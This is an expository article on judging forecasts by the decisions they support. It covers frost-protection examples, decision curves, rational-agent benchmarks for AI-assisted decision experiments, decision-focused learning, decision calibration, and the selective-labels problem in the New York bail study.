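The frost example shows where the last factor comes from. Since protecting saves 80 on a frosty night and wastes 20 on a mild one, the average saving per night compared with never protecting is $80\,TP/n-20\,FP/n$. Dividing by 80 puts the saving in units of one true positive and gives each false positive a weight of $20/80$, which equals $0.2/0.8$, the odds at the threshold. So the formula uses only the ratio of the two harms, which the threshold determines.

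Following A's forecast means protecting on 50 nights, 20 of them frosty, so its net benefit is $0.20-0.30\times0.25=0.125$. Following B's means protecting every night, which gives $0.25-0.75\times0.25=0.0625$. Multiplying the difference by 80 and by 100 nights gives 500, the regret from B's forecast in the table above.

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. Some points on the curves for the frost forecasts are:

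| Threshold | Protect every night | Follow A | Follow C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.211 |
| 0.15 | 0.118 | 0.147 | 0.118 |
| 0.30 | −0.071 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| 0.50 | −0.500 | 0 | −0.100 |

Never protecting scores 0 at every threshold, and following B always gives the same score as the better of protecting every night and never protecting. A is at least as good as the alternatives at each threshold. C has the same ROC area as A and does just as well as A at 0.30, but at 0.50, the threshold of the grower on steeper land, C is worse than having no forecast.

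Vickers and colleagues consider a hypothetical study in which 10% of men with a raised PSA have high-grade cancer. One diagnostic test detects 40% of the cancers and correctly clears 90% of the other men. Per 100 men, it finds 4 cancers and leads to 9 unnecessary biopsies, so its net benefit at a threshold of 10% is $0.04-0.09/9=0.03$. Giving everyone a biopsy has a net benefit of $0.10-0.90/9=0$, the same as giving nobody a biopsy. A statistical model does better than the test, and using it at this threshold is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any cancers. Giving everyone a biopsy is better only at thresholds below 2% or 3%. The curve stops at 20% because Vickers and colleagues think it unreasonable to require a higher risk than that before doing a biopsy.

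A decision curve assumes that everyone follows the threshold rule, so it measures the regret due to the forecast and leaves out the user's mistakes. The same net benefit formula can also score the choices people actually made. A grower who never protects has a net benefit of 0 at every threshold. If this grower had A's forecast, 0 is the best possible score at thresholds of 0.4 and above, but at lower thresholds the grower could have scored higher by using the forecast. A critic who calls the grower's behaviour a mistake therefore has to show that the grower's threshold was below 0.4, or below 0.25 if the grower had B's forecast.

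*Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* uses net benefit to compare ways of screening for opioid misuse, and reduces the curve to one number by adding up net benefit over thresholds from 0.05 to 0.50. That number depends on the range and gives equal weight to every threshold within it. The Brier score has a worse version of this problem, because half of its weight goes to thresholds above 0.5, which no doctor would use for a prostate biopsy. According to *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, net benefit is a proper score. At a single threshold it isn't strictly proper, for the same reason that a count of wrong labels isn't.

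### A rational user of the same information

In many experiments, people make a decision after seeing a chart, case notes or an AI system's advice, and the researcher has to work out what a good decision would have been. Jessica Hullman, Jason Hartline and their colleagues compare people's decisions with those of a hypothetical rational user, who sees the same information, knows how likely each outcome is given that information, and always picks the action with the best expected payoff.

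*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a choice about whether to salt a car park. Salting on a night that stays above freezing loses 10 points, failing to salt on a freezing night loses 100, and the other two outcomes lose nothing. Salting is therefore the better choice when the chance of freezing is above $10/110$, or about 9%. The forecast low is always 5°C, but its uncertainty varies, so the chance of freezing is 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9%, each equally often.

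Without a forecast, the rational user knows only the average chance of 8%, never salts, and scores −7.96 per night on average. The researchers call this the *baseline*. With a chart that shows the uncertainty, the rational user salts on the two riskier kinds of night and scores −5.69. This is the *benchmark*, the best average score anyone can expect with that chart. The difference of 2.27 is the most the chart can improve on the baseline. A chart that shows only the expected temperature can't improve on it at all, because the expected temperature is the same every night.

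In the frost example, the baseline cost is 2,000, from protecting every night, and the benchmark cost with A's forecast is 1,500. A grower who has A's forecast but waits until it reaches 50% before protecting pays 2,500, which is more than a rational grower who knows only how common frost is would pay. Comparing the grower's cost with the baseline is more informative than measuring the distance from a perfect score, because it shows whether there is any evidence that people got something useful from the forecast.

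Wu and colleagues also divide a person's shortfall into two losses. They ask how well a rational observer could do by seeing only the person's actions. If the actions vary with the real risk, the person must have picked up some information, even if they used it badly. The *belief loss* is the gap between the benchmark and this observer, and the *optimization loss* is the gap between the observer and the person. The method has trouble with yes-or-no choices. If a grower never protects, the observer learns nothing from the grower's actions, so the method assigns 500 to each loss. But if that grower read A's forecast perfectly and was waiting for a 50% risk before protecting, the whole loss of 1,000 came from the decision. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that different beliefs can lead to the same choice, and suggest asking participants for probabilities directly.

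### Designing experiments that can find a mistake

Hullman and colleagues argue that an experiment can support a claim that people decide badly only if it gives participants enough information for a rational user to work out the best choice. They reviewed 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of these, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one version of the experiment.

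Hullman and colleagues describe a hypothetical study in which people decide whether to book flights. Participants see details of a flight, a model's prediction of whether it will be delayed, and "the model's confidence in its prediction". They lose 50 cents for booking a delayed flight or turning down a punctual one. The researchers don't tell them how common delays are, or whether the confidence figure applies equally to predictions of "delay" and "no delay". If delays are rare, a model can be right 80% of the time and still be wrong about most of the delays it predicts. Participants who also see explanations follow incorrect advice more often, and the researchers conclude that explanations make people rely on AI too much. Hullman and colleagues object that even a perfect reasoner couldn't have found the best choice from this information, so the results can't show that the participants reasoned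 badly.

This objection applies to claims about bias. A randomised experiment with the same gaps could still show that one display led to lower losses than another, though it would be hard to say why. If participants have the information they need, a poor result has fewer possible explanations. They may misunderstand the task, start with the wrong idea of how common the outcome is, misread the display, update their beliefs incorrectly, or choose the wrong action given what they believe. Hullman and colleagues recommend telling participants how their choices will be scored, using the same scoring to pay and judge them, and asking for probabilities under a proper score where possible.

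Researchers can calculate the baseline and benchmark before recruiting anyone. If participants in the salting experiment earned a dollar per decision plus a cent per point, a rational user would expect 92.0 cents without the chart and 94.3 cents with it. Reading the chart would earn them only 2.3 cents more, so participants who ignored it might be behaving sensibly.

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) apply this kind of check to explanations of a model's output, such as a map of the parts of an X-ray that most affected the prediction. Software computes the explanation from the X-ray and the prediction, so it adds no information about the patient. A rational user who already has both gains nothing from it. It can only help people who don't fully use the information they have, and the most it can add depends on how much better their decisions would be if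 they did. In an example based on hospital records and chest X-rays, they put the possible improvement at about a quarter of the baseline payoff, enough to make an experiment worthwhile. If the figure had been close to zero, no explanation could have helped much.

The benchmark can also change how researchers diagnose errors after an experiment. Researchers often judge reliance on AI by outcomes, calling it good when people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares each participant with a rational user who sees both the participant's own answer and the AI's, and chooses between them. It then requires this user to accept the AI's answer as often as the participant did when the two answers differed. Any resulting drop in the rational user's score is the loss from accepting advice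 too often or too rarely. The remaining gap between that user's score and the participant's is the loss from accepting advice in the wrong cases.

They reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with advice from an AI. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. Participants accepted its answers more often than the rational user would have, but this explained little of their loss in performance, which came mostly from accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. If so, telling people to trust the AI less would do little good, and they would gain more from help in recognising when it is likely to be wrong.

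The size of that loss is less certain than its cause. The main analysis treated the experiment's data as the complete truth about how answers relate to questions, which in effect let the rational user look up the correct answers. This hindsight makes the participants look worse by comparison. The researchers report reaching the same conclusions after grouping similar cases together, which limits the problem.

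Payoffs can be as hard to determine in experiments as in hospitals. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a rational user could gain by adding a piece of information to what people's decisions already reflect. A grower who never protects has used none of the 500 that A's forecast is worth. If nobody knows the payoffs, the researchers repeat the calculation over all proper scores and look at the worst case. If one source of information does better than another on every score, as A does compared with B, it is better for all users. If each does better on some scores, neither is better for all users, and someone has to choose the payoffs. The benchmark also covers only information that the researchers have recorded, so a doctor who has examined the patient may know more than the rational user and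 could beat the benchmark.

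## Does a more accurate prediction lead to a better decision?

A more accurate prediction does not necessarily lead to a better decision, if "more accurate" means a better Brier score. In the same 100-night season, the risk of frost is 10% on half the nights and 40% on the other half. Two new forecasters, Y and Z, predict these risks. Y says 10% on the lower-risk nights and 18% on the higher-risk nights, while Z says 19% and 70%.

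| | Forecaster Y | Forecaster Z |
|---|---|---|
| States | 10% or 18% | 19% or 70% |
| Expected Brier score | 0.189 | 0.214 |
| Cost to a grower with threshold 0.2 | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Cost to a grower with threshold 0.5 | 2,500 | 3,000 |

Y is closer to the true risk on every night. But a grower with a threshold of 0.2 who follows Y never protects the crop, because Y's 18% is just below the threshold, and pays 1,000 more per season than with Z. The grower on steeper land, whose threshold is 0.5, does better with Y, because Z's 70% leads to protection that isn't worth its cost, as Forecaster C's 80% did.

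The Brier score penalises an error according to its size, but a grower loses money only when the error puts the forecast on the wrong side of the 0.2 threshold. On high-risk nights, Y's error of 22 points does this, while Z's larger error of 30 points does not.

Recalibrating either forecaster from past records would recover Forecaster A's probabilities. But even when two forecasters are calibrated, the more accurate one can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a valley has four equally common kinds of night, with frost risks of 2%, 18%, 50% and 90%. One forecaster can't tell the two riskier kinds apart and forecasts 2%, 18%, 70% and 70%, while a rival can't tell the two safer kinds apart and forecasts 10%, 10%, 50% and 90%. Both are calibrated, and the rival has the better Brier score. But a grower with a threshold of 0.15 does better with the first forecaster, because the rival's 10% forecast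 would lead the grower to leave the crop unprotected on nights when the risk is 18%.

A plot of each forecaster's expected loss against the threshold shows which forecaster is better at each threshold. Y has the lower expected loss for thresholds between 0.10 and 0.18 and between 0.4 and 0.7, Z has the lower expected loss between 0.18 and 0.4, and elsewhere they lead to the same actions. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) calls this plot a *Murphy diagram*. In the paper's scaling, the area under a forecaster's curve is half the Brier score, so Y has the better Brier score because its area is smaller, even though its curve is higher in the middle. Dimitriadis and colleagues point out that if one forecaster's curve is lower at every threshold, that forecaster is better on every proper score. In that case, greater accuracy means better decisions for everyone who follows the threshold rule.

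### Quality and value

Meteorologists distinguish a forecast's quality from its value. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) defines *quality* as the match between forecasts and what happened, and *value* as the benefit decision-makers get from using the forecasts. Murphy says their relationship is nonlinear, and that value may not always rise with quality unless one considers quality's several aspects. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) quotes his remark that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and acquire it only by influencing what users decide.

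A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but little value, according to the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research. It is almost always right, but nobody would have planned for rain anyway. Forecaster A's forecasts likewise have no value to the grower on steeper land, who would leave the crop exposed with or without them. The group also describes a model that correctly predicts scattered thunderstorms in a region but puts them in the wrong spots. Most standard measures would score it badly, though it could be very useful to someone writing the region's public forecast.

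An airport where a missed fog event would have serious consequences can protect itself by acting on an unexaggerated forecast even when the probability of fog is low. The working group suggests that deliberately forecasting such events too often may be justified. That could give the airport the same protection, but it would mislead anyone who weighs missed events and false alarms differently.

Forecasters sometimes adjust probabilities to produce a particular result. In *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023), Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei describe an example from the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, where they work. Over most of the Australian tropics in summer, whenever the chance of rain exceeds 34%, the Bureau's meteorologists raise the stated chance of a thunderstorm to at least 30%, which puts a thunderstorm icon on the public forecast.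 Someone who sees "30%" can't tell whether it is an estimate or a number chosen to display the icon.

Loveday and colleagues recommend changing the score instead. An evaluator can choose a proper score that puts most weight on the thresholds that matter. If a city cancels its fireworks when the chance of a storm exceeds 60%, for example, the score can put most of its weight around 60%. The score stays strictly proper as long as every threshold keeps some weight. Z would beat Y if most of the weight were between 0.18 and 0.4.

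### Two weather models compared by cost

In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig (2025) looked for reversals of this kind in real forecasts. They compared IFS ENS, the conventional physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model trained on past weather. For dates throughout 2021, each model produced 50 possible versions of the weather up to 15 days ahead. For each place and day in Europe, Raeth and Ludwig found the action with the lowest average cost across the 50 versions, then calculated what that action would have cost in the weather that occurred.

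The researchers could not find a published payoff formula for any weather-related decision, so they wrote plausible ones. In the frost task, plants die if the temperature falls to a critical level, which the researchers varied from −4°C to 4°C. They also varied how bad a missed frost was compared with needless protection. The heat task has the same structure, with critical temperatures from 30°C to 38°C. In the wind task, a wind farm operator promises in advance to deliver some share of the farm's capacity and pays a penalty for any shortfall.

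The standard score for such forecasts, the continuous ranked probability score, in effect adds up Brier scores over every possible cut-off temperature or wind speed. On that score the two models were close in all three tasks. Their costs were further apart in two of them:

| Task | Cost with the machine-learning model, compared with the conventional one |
|---|---|
| Frost, hardy crops, 15 days ahead | up to 15% lower |
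| Frost, sensitive crops, 15 days ahead | up to 11% higher |
| Heat, high critical temperatures, 10 days ahead | up to 9% lower |
| Wind power | slightly lower |

So two growers with different crops should prefer different models, but they could not have learned this from the standard score. A score that covers all temperatures gives little weight to the few degrees around a crop's critical level. The wind task fits this explanation. The best promise there depends on the whole range of wind speeds, and Raeth and Ludwig suggest that this is why the costs differed so little.

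The percentages are the largest differences over many combinations of payoffs, from one year of weather. Following earlier work, the researchers also scored the two models against different reconstructions of that year's weather. If the reconstructions differ by even a fraction of a degree near a critical temperature, some of the difference in cost could come from the reconstructions rather than the models. The reversal between hardy and sensitive crops is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

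Raeth and Ludwig's main measure is the *cost gap*, the difference between the cost that a forecast implies and the cost that follows. Differences were larger on this measure: the machine-learning model's gap was up to 19% smaller for hardy crops and up to 15% larger for sensitive ones. But the cost gap is less trustworthy than the costs themselves, because Raeth and Ludwig took the absolute gap for each case before averaging. Suppose a grower leaves the crop exposed on a night with a true frost risk of 10%. A forecast of 10% implies a cost of 10, and the actual cost is 0 or 100, so the average gap is $0.9\times10+0.1\times90=18$. A forecast of 0% implies no cost, so its average gap is only 10. Unlike the simulated costs, the cost gap can therefore reward overconfidence, as can the absolute difference between a probability and an outcome. Raeth and Ludwig report signs that the machine-learning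 model was the more overconfident of the two for temperature, which might have made its cost gap look better.

### Training a model on the cost of its decisions

Raeth and Ludwig used payoffs to compare finished models, whereas *decision-focused learning* uses them to train the model. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) describes the usual pipeline as having two stages. An analyst first fits a model to predict the unknown quantities, typically by minimising squared error, without taking the action into account. The analyst then enters the predictions into a program that finds the best action.

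Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, replace the squared error with the cost of acting on the prediction. Let $c$ be the list of true costs (for example, the minutes each road will take), $\hat c$ the predicted costs, and $w^*(\cdot)$ the choice that would be cheapest if the costs in brackets were right. Their loss is

$$\ell(\hat c,c)=c^{\top}w^*(\hat c)-c^{\top}w^*(c).$$

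The first term is the true cost of the choice based on the prediction, and the second is the true cost of the best choice in hindsight. The difference is regret relative to perfect foresight. Because the second term is the same for every model, subtracting it doesn't change how the models rank.

Suppose a driver can take a flat road, which always takes 30 minutes, or a hill road, which takes 20 minutes unless rain reaches level 3 and floods it. The driver's model must be a straight line that predicts the hill road's time from the rain level $x$. The line with the smallest squared error is $12+12x$. Another possible line is $5+10x$.

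| Rain level | Actual minutes on the hill road | Least-squares line | Decision-focused line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 12 | 5 |
| 1 | 20 | 24 | 15 |
| 2 | 20 | 36 | 25 |
| 3 | 60 | 48 | 35 |
| **Average squared error** | | 120 | 225 |
| **Minutes lost by wrong choices** | | 10 | 0 |

At rain level 2, the least-squares line predicts 36 minutes for the hill road, so the driver takes the flat road and loses 10 minutes. The other line fits the times much worse, but a driver using it always takes the faster road because it crosses 30 minutes in the right place. No straight line can fit the sudden jump at level 3, so any line will have errors, and decision-focused training moves them to where they don't affect the choice.

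This loss is hard to minimise because a small change in the line usually changes no choices. The loss stays flat and then jumps, which gives the usual training methods no direction to follow. Elmachtoub and Grigas instead train on a smoother substitute that is never below the true loss. They prove that, with full knowledge of how the data arise, minimising the substitute also minimises the true loss if the costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their average. In their simulated route-finding problems, a linear model trained this way beat random forests, a much more flexible method, even when the true relationship was far from linear.

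Decision-focused training has an advantage only when the model can't fit the truth. When it can, Liu notes, decision-focused training may learn more slowly from the same data because it discards information. At rain level 0, the driver's decision-focused line is 15 minutes too low, but the choice of road is still right, so the loss measures no error to learn from. With enough data and a model that can represent A's probabilities, ordinary training on the Brier score would learn them, and they are the best available for both growers.

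The drawback of decision-focused training is that its output suits only one set of payoffs. For the grower with a threshold of 0.2, following Z costs 1,500 a season, the same as following A, so a model trained on this grower's costs could end up like either one. If the grower on steeper land used that model, the bill could be 3,000, compared with 2,500 for never protecting. The first grower would have the same problem if the cost of protection rose to 50.

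We also can no longer check the output as a prediction. When Z outputs 70%, frost follows only 40% of the time. That would normally be a reason to distrust the model, but here it may be the intended result of training. In the driver's example, the line $1000x-2470$ also leads to the correct choice every time, but it predicts that the hill road will take minus 470 minutes at rain level 2. Without a meaningful prediction, we can't split a decision's regret between the forecast and the choice. Elmachtoub and Grigas mention mixing their loss with squared error to keep the predictions closer to the data, which should reduce the problem but doesn't guarantee calibration.

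### Making a general prediction safe to act on

The alternative is to keep the output a probability and establish how good it has to be before users can safely act on it. Full calibration is enough, because a user who knows only a fully calibrated forecast can do no better than treat the stated probability as correct.

For a single yes-or-no event such as frost, full calibration is a reasonable goal. It becomes impractical when a model gives probabilities for many outcomes at once, such as dozens of possible diagnoses, because there are too many combinations to check. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) states that the amount of data needed to calibrate an existing model without making it less accurate grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

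*Decision calibration* asks for less. In the version that Kiyani and colleagues use, one sorts the cases by the action that the forecast favours, and within each group the average forecast must equal the average outcome. If $f(X)$ is the forecast and $Y$ the outcome, then for every action $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(X)\text{ favours }a\}\,(Y-f(X))\big]=0,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The number of checks is the number of actions, however many different forecasts there are.

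Suppose Forecaster D says 10% on low-risk nights, and on high-risk nights says 30% or 50% at random, each half the time. D isn't fully calibrated, since frost comes on 40% of the nights when D says 30%. But D is decision calibrated for a grower with a threshold of 0.2. On the nights this grower protects, D's forecasts average 40% and frost comes 40% of the time, and the 10% forecasts are also right. D's forecasts imply a bill of 1,500 for the season, which matches the expected bill.

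The guarantee doesn't carry over to a grower who pays 45 a night for protection. This grower protects only on the 25 nights when D forecasts a 50% risk, and the true risk on those nights is 40%. D's forecasts imply a total bill of 2,375, but the expected bill is 2,625, which is more than if the grower never protected. To cover both growers, D would have to pass the checks for both thresholds. Kiyani and colleagues show that one forecaster can be decision calibrated for a list of decision problems, as long as the list is known in advance.

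They also prove a result about a cautious user who knows which checks a forecaster has passed. This user considers every pattern of true risks consistent with passing those checks, and picks the rule with the best expected payoff under the least favourable pattern. If the forecaster is decision calibrated for the user's problem, the best such rule is to act as if the forecast were correct, and this remains so if the forecaster passes further checks.

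This guarantee covers the worst case, and a better rule may exist in the actual one. Suppose the true risk was 10% on the nights when D forecast 30%, and 70% on an equal number of nights when it forecast 50%. The average would still be 40%, and D would still pass for the grower with a threshold of 0.2. But that grower would be wasting money on the nights given 30%, and could find this out from good records.

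For forecasters that pass weaker checks, Kiyani and colleagues derive more cautious rules. If a user knows only that the forecasts are right on average over all cases, the cautious rule is to ignore the individual forecasts and act on their average. A grower with a frost threshold of 0.2 would then protect the crop every night, at a cost of 2,000. If the user knows that the forecasts are right on average within each of several ranges, the rule is to act on the average for the range the forecast falls in. When the forecasts are better than the user knows, acting on these averages leads to higher losses than acting on the forecasts themselves.

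Kiyani and colleagues tested the cautious rule on two public datasets. In the first, a bicycle-hire scheme uses a demand forecast to choose between three staffing levels. In the second, an investor uses predicted house prices to choose between three levels of investment. The models were trained with ordinary squared error, which tends to leave errors that are uncorrelated with the predictions, and the cautious rule relied only on that property. On ordinary test data, the cautious rule earned about 2% less than taking the forecast at face value for bicycles and 4% less for houses. When the researchers altered the outcomes to hurt the face-value rule as much as that property allowed, the cautious rule earned about 5% and 7% more. Whether the cautious rule is worth using therefore depends on how likely such a change is. The experiment doesn't measure that likelihood, because the researchers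 constructed the change themselves. The theory assumes that the property holds exactly, that the list of actions is finite, and that users care only about average payoffs.

*Omniprediction* covers a whole family of payoffs without needing a list of users. It starts with a set of rival rules, such as "protect when the evening temperature is below some level". A predictor is an *omnipredictor* if all users whose payoffs belong to the family can act on its predictions and do at least as well, up to a small error, as they would with the best rival rule for their payoffs. The predictor is trained only once, even though the best rival rule may differ between users.

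One way to achieve this is to calibrate the forecasts separately on the nights when each rival rule would protect the crop and the nights when it wouldn't. Suppose the forecast is 40% and a rival rule would leave the crop exposed. If frost comes on 40% of such nights, a grower with a threshold of 0.2 does worse by following the rival than by protecting, and the same reasoning works at every other threshold. The guarantee covers only the rival rules included in the calibration. Forecaster B, who says 25% every night, is an omnipredictor relative to rules that do the same thing every night, but not relative to a rule that can tell the two kinds of night apart.

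### Choosing an approach

Decision-focused learning makes most sense when one organisation makes the same decision many times, knows its payoffs and expects them to stay the same, and has to use a model too simple to fit the data everywhere. Choosing delivery routes can come close to meeting these conditions. A delivery firm may care little whether the predicted times are right if the vans arrive sooner, and it can see the result in its fuel and wage bills.

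A general probability is better when users have different payoffs, when the payoffs are disputed or likely to change, or when someone will later need to find out what went wrong. Most decisions in hospitals and courts have at least one of these features. For a single yes-or-no event, the forecaster can aim for full calibration and let each user apply a threshold. Decision calibration is more useful when there are many possible outcomes and the decisions are known in advance, and omniprediction is more useful when the decisions aren't known. The cautious rules suit a user who must use someone else's model and knows little about its calibration.

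Someone who prefers general probability forecasts can still consider payoffs when choosing a model. A grower can compare what several general forecasts would each have cost on past nights, as Raeth and Ludwig did, and use the one with the lowest cost. Because the forecasts are still probabilities, a neighbour with a different crop can run the same comparison and choose a different one.

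## What can be measured when outcomes are seen only for some decisions?

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The court finds out whether a released defendant comes back, but nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have. The grower's thermometer, in contrast, records frost whatever the grower does.

Researchers call this problem *selective labels*, where a label is the recorded outcome of a case. *The Selective Labels Problem* explains that the defendants whose outcomes we see aren't a random sample, because judges chose them. Similarly, a bank sees repayment only on the loans it made, and an employer sees the work only of the people it hired.

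### How much the missing outcomes could matter

Suppose a model rates 100 defendants as high risk. Judges release 60 of them, and 30 of those 60 miss a court date, a rate of 50%. The other 40 stay in jail, so we can't observe whether they would have missed court. The rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the 40 would have missed court, to 70%, if all of them would have.

In general, let $r$ be the share of the group that judges release, $m$ the share of released people who miss court, and $u$ the unknown share of jailed people who would have missed it. The rate for the whole group is

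$$q = rm+(1-r)u.$$

Since $u$ can be anything from 0 to 1, $q$ lies between $rm$ and $rm+(1-r)$. The width of that range is $1-r$, the share of defendants in jail. Collecting more cases doesn't narrow the range. With 10,000 defendants and the same proportions, the rate could still be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

This makes it hard to check the model's calibration. Suppose it gave each of the 100 people a 65% chance of missing court. The 50% rate among those released suggests the model overstates the risk. But if 35 of the 40 people in jail would have missed court, the total would be 65, exactly as the model predicted. That could happen if the judges had good *private information*, meaning facts they saw that were missing from the model's data, such as a defendant's vague answers about where he was staying.

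The record does establish that half of the released people missed court. Any private information the judges had is already reflected in whom they released, so it isn't a reason to discount that figure.

An analyst can get a single number for $q$ by assuming that the jailed people would have behaved like released people with similar records. Here that gives $u=0.5$ and a rate of 50%. But if judges are good at spotting risk that the records don't show, the assumption is wrong, and it makes the judges look worse than they are.

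### The New York bail study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues tried to compare judges with a model despite this problem. Their study covers 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They started with 1,460,462 cases and dropped those in which no judge had to make a release decision, for example because the police had issued a ticket or the court had disposed of the case at the first hearing.

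The researchers chose bail because it is close to a pure prediction problem. The law requires judges to base the decision on what the defendant would do if released, and leaves guilt and punishment for later. New York has judges consider only the risk that a defendant won't return to court, while most other states also have them consider the risk of new crimes. In the study's New York results, "crime" therefore refers to missed court dates unless otherwise stated.

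Their model used gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds up the predictions of many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The inputs were the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, including any earlier missed court dates, but not race. The researchers trained the model on 80% of a working set of 554,689 cases and tested it on the rest. They kept another 203,338 cases in a "lock box" for a final check, so that repeated use of the test data couldn't make the final results look better than they were.

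Judges released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed court. The researchers asked whether a court using the model's ranking could have had fewer missed court dates, fewer people in jail, or both. They made three comparisons to study this, each requiring stronger assumptions than the one before.

### The riskiest people whom judges released

The simplest comparison uses only outcomes that the court observed. The model predicted a 62.6% chance of missing court for the riskiest 1% of defendants. Judges released 48.5% of these defendants, and 56.3% of those released missed court, nearly four times the average for all released defendants. Of those released from this group, 62.7% were rearrested for new crimes, and 4.8% for murder, rape or robbery.

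The model's probability was somewhat too high for the people judges released, but its ranking was clearly informative. The judges' decisions to release people in this group can't be defended by saying they picked out the safe ones, because these results are for the people they picked. For the whole 1%, including those in jail, the formula above gives a rate of missed court dates between 27% and 79%.

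Whether these releases were mistakes depends on how bad jail is compared with a missed court date. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a stay in a New York jail averages about two months, that jailing someone costs around $30,000 a year, and that detention can make people lose their jobs and make a guilty finding more likely. Someone who thinks two months in jail does more than 56% as much harm as a missed court date could reasonably release even this group.

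A high threshold for detention would explain why judges release people at the top of the risk ranking, but not why they jail so many others, most of whom have a much lower predicted risk. Judges might have private information that explains those detentions, but we can't test this because we don't observe what the detained people would have done if released.

### Lenient and strict judges

The researchers got around this by comparing judges with each other. Which judge hears a case in New York depends mostly on who is working in the courtroom that day. The researchers found no relationship between a judge's leniency and defendants' recorded characteristics among cases from the same borough, courthouse, day of the week and year. So lenient and strict judges see similar defendants, almost as if cases were assigned at random.

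Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 defendants. The lenient judge jails 10 and releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge jails 20 and releases 80, of whom 15 miss court. Because the two groups of defendants are alike, the strict judge's 10 extra detentions prevented about 3 missed court dates.

The outcomes of the lenient judge's 90 released defendants are all known. If a policy jailed the 10 of them whom the model ranks as riskiest, and 6 of those 10 had missed court, 12 missed dates would remain.

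| | Jailed | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 10 | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 20 | 80 | 15 |
| Lenient judge, then the model's 10 riskiest | 20 | 80 | 12 |

The new policy keeps the lenient judge's 10 detainees in jail and only adds more people, so we never need to know what those 10 would have done if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* describes a general version of this method, called *contraction*, and tests it on data from health care and insurance as well as criminal justice.

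In the actual study, the researchers used 577 groups of cases that shared a courthouse and a time period and had at least five judges each. Within each group, they sorted the judges into fifths by leniency. Compared with the most lenient fifth, the stricter judges jailed 13.0 percentage points more of their defendants and had 18.7% fewer missed court dates. If they had instead chosen the additional defendants to jail in order of predicted risk, the same increase in jailing would have cut missed dates by 32.9%. They could have matched the 18.7% reduction by jailing only 6.3 points more, about half the increase.

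The reason is that the stricter judges' extra detentions were spread across the risk ranking. Judges in the second most lenient fifth could have made all their extra detentions by jailing the riskiest 12.0% of defendants, but only 33.2% of those detentions came from that group.

This is much better evidence of misprediction than the release of the riskiest 1%. If all judges ranked defendants as the model does and differed only in how much they dislike jailing people, the additional defendants jailed by a stricter judge would be the next riskiest on the list. The strict judges didn't choose that way, so different thresholds alone don't explain their decisions.

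The method still has two weak points. First, the lenient judges have already removed some people before the model chooses anyone, which gives the model an advantage. If the most lenient judges were unusually good at spotting bad risks that the data don't show, some of the credit for the 32.9% would belong to them. The researchers looked for signs of this and report finding none. Second, a strict judge may rank people by something other than the chance of a missed court date, such as the danger of violence. A poor score on missed dates then doesn't show that the judge predicts poorly.

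We also can't use contraction to learn whether the lenient judges' own detentions were necessary. A city that wants to detain a smaller share of defendants than its most lenient judges do needs to know what happens when the people those judges detain are released.

### Re-ranking everyone

Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a policy that ignores the judges' decisions and jails people strictly in order of predicted risk. The policy is easy to score when it jails people the judges released, but not when it releases people the judges jailed, because no one observed what those people would have done if released. The researchers *imputed* these missing outcomes, or filled them in, from released defendants with similar records. They drew the imputed outcomes from cases that weren't used to train or test the model, so that the same chance patterns couldn't improve both the ranking and its score.

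The published figures are large. At the judges' own release rate, the model's ranking would reduce missed court dates by 24.7%. At the judges' own rate of missed court dates, it would reduce the number of people jailed by 41.9%. The rates of release and missed dates given earlier turn these percentages into approximate counts:

| For every 1,000 defendants | Jailed | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' decisions | 264 | 112 |
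| Model's ranking, same number jailed | 264 | 84 |
| Model's ranking, same number of missed dates | 153 | 112 |

Reporting both ends this way avoids having to say how many missed court dates are as bad as one person's time in jail. If the imputed outcomes are right, anyone who wants fewer missed court dates or less jail time should prefer the model's ranking, however they weigh one against the other.

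Judges may have jailed some people because of something that isn't in the file, so those people may have been more likely to miss court than similar people who were released. Suppose a policy based on predicted risk jails 10 people whom judges released, half of whom missed court, and frees 10 people whom judges jailed. If similar released people missed court 10% of the time, the swap should prevent 5 missed dates and add 1. If the true rate for the 10 freed people was 30%, the swap would add 3 and still prevent a net 2. The gain would disappear only if their true rate was 50%, five times the imputed one. When a ranking separates people widely, following it can therefore reduce missed dates even if judges knew a good deal that the file leaves out, though the size of the gain is less certain than its direction.

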